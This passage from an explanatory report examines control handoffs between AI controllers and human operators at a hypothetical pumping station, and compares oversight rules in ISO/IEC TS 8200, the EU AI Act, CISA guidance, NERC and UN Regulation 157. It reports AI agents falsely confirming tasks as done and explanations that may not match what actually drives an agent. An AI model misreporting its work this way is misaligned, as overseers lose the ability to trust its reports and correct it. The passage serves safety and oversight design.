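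Limits on actions can work whatever the AI system intends. A rule in valve A's own controller could prevent the valve from shutting unless the pump has stopped or a meter shows flow in pipe B. This would block Controller 2's plan even if nobody discovered the plan. But designers have to foresee which individually harmless actions are dangerous in combination. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent investigating a software failure that can select an unreviewed version of the software and can also direct customer traffic to the selected version. Separate permissions for the two actions would not stop the agent from doing both.

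Zhang and colleagues point out in their study of purchasing agents that a limit can block an AI system's action but cannot make the system act. If the AI system left the pump off while the tank emptied, a list of forbidden commands would not help, and the station would need a fallback that starts the pump. In a simulation of airline customer service, their enforcement software raised one large model's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent. It did not change the success rate of a smaller model, which rarely broke the rules and failed for other reasons.

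At a handoff, the operator can also cancel pending commands. This stops Controller 2's valve command if it is already in the queue, but not if Controller 2 won't create it until 14:10. Registering a new authority number covers both cases, because the equipment then rejects anything Controller 2 sends. Cancelling also carries a risk, because if the AI system has opened a drain valve and queued a command to shut it, clearing the queue leaves the drain open. The operator also can't recall a command that the equipment has already carried out, or a message that the contractor has already acted on by going to work on a valve.

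The most thorough option is to discard the old controller's internal state. Staff verify the plant and start a new AI system with the confirmed readings, current limits and open jobs. This removes Controller 2's false record of valve B, unless someone copies that controller's stored memory to the new system. The facts must come from the plant, not from the old agent's receipts. In one set of runs that Pakhomov and colleagues used, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of these the system held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set.

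A fresh start also loses useful history, such as why the last controller slowed the pump or which remedy it had tried. The incoming controller must still match the current pump command for a bumpless transfer. It will also have its own internal state, and if it runs on the same model and receives the same misleading signal from valve B's position switch, it may form the same plan.

### Are human operators any easier to read?

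One argument holds that it is unfair to require an AI system to reveal its plans before it may run a pump, because plants have always depended on human operators whose minds nobody can read and whose next actions are uncertain. People's stated intentions only partly predict what they do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites a correlation of about 0.47 between the two, which means that intentions account for about 22 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

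Colleagues can understand a human operator in ways that do not yet work as well for AI systems. They can ask why the operator wants to shut valve A. If the reason involves a mistake about valve B, the answer will probably mention valve B, and someone with the same training is likely to notice the mistake. Shared training also helps colleagues guess what the operator will do in an unfamiliar situation. An AI system can explain its actions fluently, but the explanation may not match what is driving them.

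Decades of research have also shown what makes operators likely to fail, such as fatigue or lack of practice, so designers know where to add checks. Knowledge of how AI agents fail is much newer, and some of it goes out of date when a supplier replaces the model. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to move into it. People make similar mistakes, but designers have a better idea of when to expect them.

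Engineers can save an AI system's full working context, replay its decisions and run copies of it through thousands of simulated valve faults, which they can't do with a person. The comparison with people is therefore a good argument against demanding complete transparency, but it does little to justify giving a new AI system the freedom of an experienced operator. The company would first need a record of how that model fails at that station, and would have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever the model changed.

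## What do laws and standards require?

Rules on AI in infrastructure mostly require that a person can oversee the system and step in. They rarely specify how much warning that person must get, and they don't require a company to show that the person could take over successfully. Older rules for power grids and automated cars do set time limits, and the grid rules also require a yearly test.

The table lists what five sources require when control changes hands. They are a specification on AI controllability from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, the EU's AI Act, guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners, NERC's standards for the North American grid, and UN Regulation 157, which governs cars that steer and control their own speed within a lane.

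| Rule | Named controller | Warning time | Verified state | Fallback | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (voluntary) | An authorised person or other agent | "Reasonable" | The AI system must show its state to the controller | Safe states identified during design | Results of verification and validation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A competent person assigned to oversight | No figure | No check required at the handoff | A way to halt the system in a safe state | Automatic logs |
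| CISA and partners (voluntary) | Clear roles, with humans responsible for safety | No figure | A known good state, checked with other sensors | Conventional automation or manual control | The AI system's inputs and outputs, with times |
| NERC grid standards | Roles set out in a plan | Backup working within two hours | Receivers repeat spoken instructions | Backup control centre | Results of a yearly test |
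| UN Regulation 157 | The driver | Normally at least 10 seconds | The car checks the driver's attention | The car slows to a stop | Each handoff, with its time |

### A specification for controllable AI

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), deals with handoffs more directly than the other AI documents. In a transfer, the outgoing controller releases a set of "control points", such as switches or software functions, and the incoming controller takes them over, which can include confirming the transfer. At the pumping station, the speed setting and the valve commands would be separate control points, so an operator could take over one and leave the other with the AI system.

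Under the specification, an AI system is controllable if it can represent its state to the controller and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The specification recommends that designers choose states that qualified people can observe and that last long enough to test. It also notes that a system built with deep learning may always have states that nobody has identified.

The specification counts uncertain states as unsafe, so an operator who cannot tell whether the pump is safe to speed up should treat the station as unsafe until somebody finds out. It also separates safety from correct operation, because a system can work exactly as specified and still be in an unsafe state. For example, the AI system could hold the tank level perfectly while pipe A leaks.

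The specification has clauses on uncertainty during a transfer and on the cost of the transfer. Uncertainty can affect both the AI system and the person taking over. Cost includes time, energy, materials and side effects on the surroundings. If a false alarm makes the operator spend ten minutes on one pump, the cost includes ten minutes' less attention to the other twelve stations. Ideally, a transfer stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity and interrupts both sides as little as possible. A water company would have to decide what is reasonable.

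A station could meet both conditions for controllability and still pass on wrong information about the plant during a handoff. The AI system could obey every command and display its record that valve B is open when the valve is shut. The conditions concern the AI system's own state, so the company would need separate checks on the plant.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 is a technical specification, not a law, so it binds a company only if a contract or regulation requires it. A water company could, for instance, write the specification's two conditions into the purchase contract for an AI controller and require the supplier to test that the controller meets them.

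### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Aviation has its own rules, which are to take the Act's requirements into account.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Other articles require the system to keep automatic logs and the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the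 necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products covered by EU product-safety law, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

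The first date was originally 2 August 2026. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, even if technical standards are published late.

Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier can also keep selling units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. An AI controller installed at the pumping station in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting Article 14. If it was intended for use by a public authority, the supplier and the authority would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The supplier may replace the underlying AI model several times while the controller is in service, and the exemption would end if a replacement counted as a significant design change.

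The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) calls this a helpful clarification for businesses, because fewer operational systems fall into the high-risk category.

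The line may be hard to draw for the pumping station. Keeping the tank reasonably full and saving electricity sounds like optimisation, but a failure of the AI system could overload pipe A or leave the fire service without water. If the motor drive enforces the speed cap and a conventional controller takes over reliably, the supplier could argue that such a failure endangers nobody, and the rules on human oversight might then not apply to the system at all. That would be reasonable if somebody had tested the fallback, but less so if the supplier had only assumed it worked.

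An explanatory passage in the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. On that reading, the Act might cover an AI system that monitors the pressure in a pipe but not one that runs the pump.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and its partners wrote their guidance for the people who run physical plant, and NSA (2025) announced its release on 3 December 2025. The guidance is more practical than Article 14 about the fallback. CISA and its partners want operators to have a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds at which the plant stops using AI, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They also want incident plans to explain how staff would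 bypass or replace the AI system.

The guidance comes closer than the other AI documents to requiring state verification. The agencies tell companies to establish a known good state for the plant and to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. Logs should identify the AI system separately from other machines and users, so investigators can tell which controller sent a command. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

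But the guidance is voluntary, and it lets each company set the thresholds, the warning time and the frequency of drills. It also warns that current international AI standards mostly suit office and data systems, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires.

Two documents from 2026 cover related topics, but neither replaces it. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies wrote it, mainly about agents in ordinary IT systems. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Giving an agent free command of the pumping station would go against that advice. The agencies also warn against checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts, because an attacker could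 exploit a permission that is no longer valid. With the authority numbers described earlier, the equipment checks every command, which addresses a similar problem.

The other document, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), describes a guide that NIST intends to develop for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The guide would address fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. One example is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully and openly while alerting human supervisors. The guide could specify how early the alert should come, but NIST is still collecting examples and comments.

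### Exact rules for power grids

NERC's standards are mandatory in the United States. Its standard on operator communication, COM-002, covers commands to change or preserve the state of the grid. When one operator gives another such a command by voice, they must use read-back, in which the recipient repeats the command. Companies must assess at least once a year how well their staff follow the procedure. The read-back requirement applies to speech between people, so it would not cover a command that an AI agent sent over a network.

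EOP-008, the standard on the loss of a control centre, requires the organisations that run the grid to have a plan for moving to backup facilities within two hours. The plan must set out who does what and how they will manage the risks during the transition. Every year, the organisations must simulate the loss of the main centre, measure how long the transition takes, and run the backup for at least two continuous hours.

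A grid can fail even within this limit. In the 2003 blackout, outages began to spread rapidly less than two hours after FirstEnergy's alarms failed. A company could meet the deadline and still be moving its operators when the power went out, so the plan for the transition matters as much as the limit. The drill also begins with a loss that everyone knows about, whereas FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarms had failed.

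### Exact rules for automated driving

UN Regulation 157, which countries that apply it use to approve new car models, sets out how an automated driving system must hand control back to the driver. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that must become more insistent within four seconds, and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down and stops with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after issuing the demand before it begins the manoeuvre, but can begin at once after a severe failure.

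The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour and now allows up to 130. At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop. Unless it slows down earlier, the car must therefore drive itself safely for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after requesting that the driver take over.

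If the car knows in advance that it will reach the end of a permitted road, it must warn the driver early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. The same reasoning works for a plant:

$$\text{latest request}=\text{deadline}-\text{time allowed for a response}-\text{time the fallback needs}$$

Suppose the AI system at the pumping station must stop at 18:00. The operator has 20 minutes to respond, and switching to the conventional controller and checking it takes another 5 minutes, so the AI system must make its request by 17:35. A request at 17:30, as in the earlier example, would leave five minutes to spare.

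The regulation also requires the car to keep confirming, while the system is driving, that the driver is available to take over, using signals such as eye movements or use of the controls. If the driver responds to a transition demand by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it gives up control. The AI Act requires competent overseers but does not require the AI system to check that one is present.

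Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in driving studies, so most drivers should be able to make a first response in time. However, neither the time limit nor the attention check shows that they have understood the situation.

### Oversight without a takeover test

A company could satisfy much of Article 14 and still have an operator who cannot take over in time. Suppose the station has a clear display, a trained operator and a working override, but at night the operator is on call an hour away and the tank can overflow within 50 minutes. A timed drill would reveal this problem.

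The AI Act requires suppliers to test high-risk systems and manage their risks, so a careful supplier could include such a drill. But Article 14 sets no maximum time for regaining control and no minimum success rate for operators. The guidance from CISA and its partners also calls for thorough tests of the AI system but sets no pass mark for the people who would take over from it.

Researchers comparing these documents describe a similar gap. Sharma and Pursiainen write that policies such as the AI Act set broad boundaries but rarely turn them into detailed operating requirements, while standards are voluntary but often more precise. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues list unsafe handoffs in *SoK* (2026) among the ways people can lose effective control of AI in infrastructure. They conclude that existing frameworks offer useful principles but little help with safety-critical timing, old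 equipment or supplier-controlled models.

### How exact should the rules be?

The main argument for flexible rules is that plants differ far more than cars do, so a single legal minimum warning time would be wrong for most plants most of the time. A ten-second warning makes sense for a car on a motorway, but it would be far too short for an operator who must find out why a pump has a speed cap, and far too long for the fusion plasma described earlier. Even at one pumping station, the safe time is about 50 minutes at night and three and a half hours by day.

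Exact rules can also become outdated or encourage companies to do only the minimum. If the rule allows two hours, a grid company that could move to its backup centre in 20 minutes has little legal reason to do so. Detailed duties also cost money. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendment mostly gave more time without fixing this.

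But general rules can also be burdensome to follow. One reason the European Union gave for the delay was that technical standards were late, and without them companies faced a heavier burden than expected. If a rule only requires "effective" oversight, a supplier has to guess what an inspector will accept. With an exact requirement, such as demonstrating a takeover within 20 minutes, the supplier knows what to build and when it has succeeded. Exact rules also make it easier for inspectors to compare companies, and harder for a company to pass by describing good intentions.

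The law could set an exact method instead of a single time limit for every plant. It could require each company to calculate how long its fallback stays safe, show in unannounced drills that staff can take over within that time, and repeat the drills after a major change to the AI system. The pumping station's limit would be 50 minutes at night, while a chemical plant's might be five minutes. Regulators would still need to check the calculations, since a company could make its drills easier by overestimating how long the fallback stays safe. They would also need staff who understand each kind of plant, which would make this approach more expensive to enforce than a single limit.
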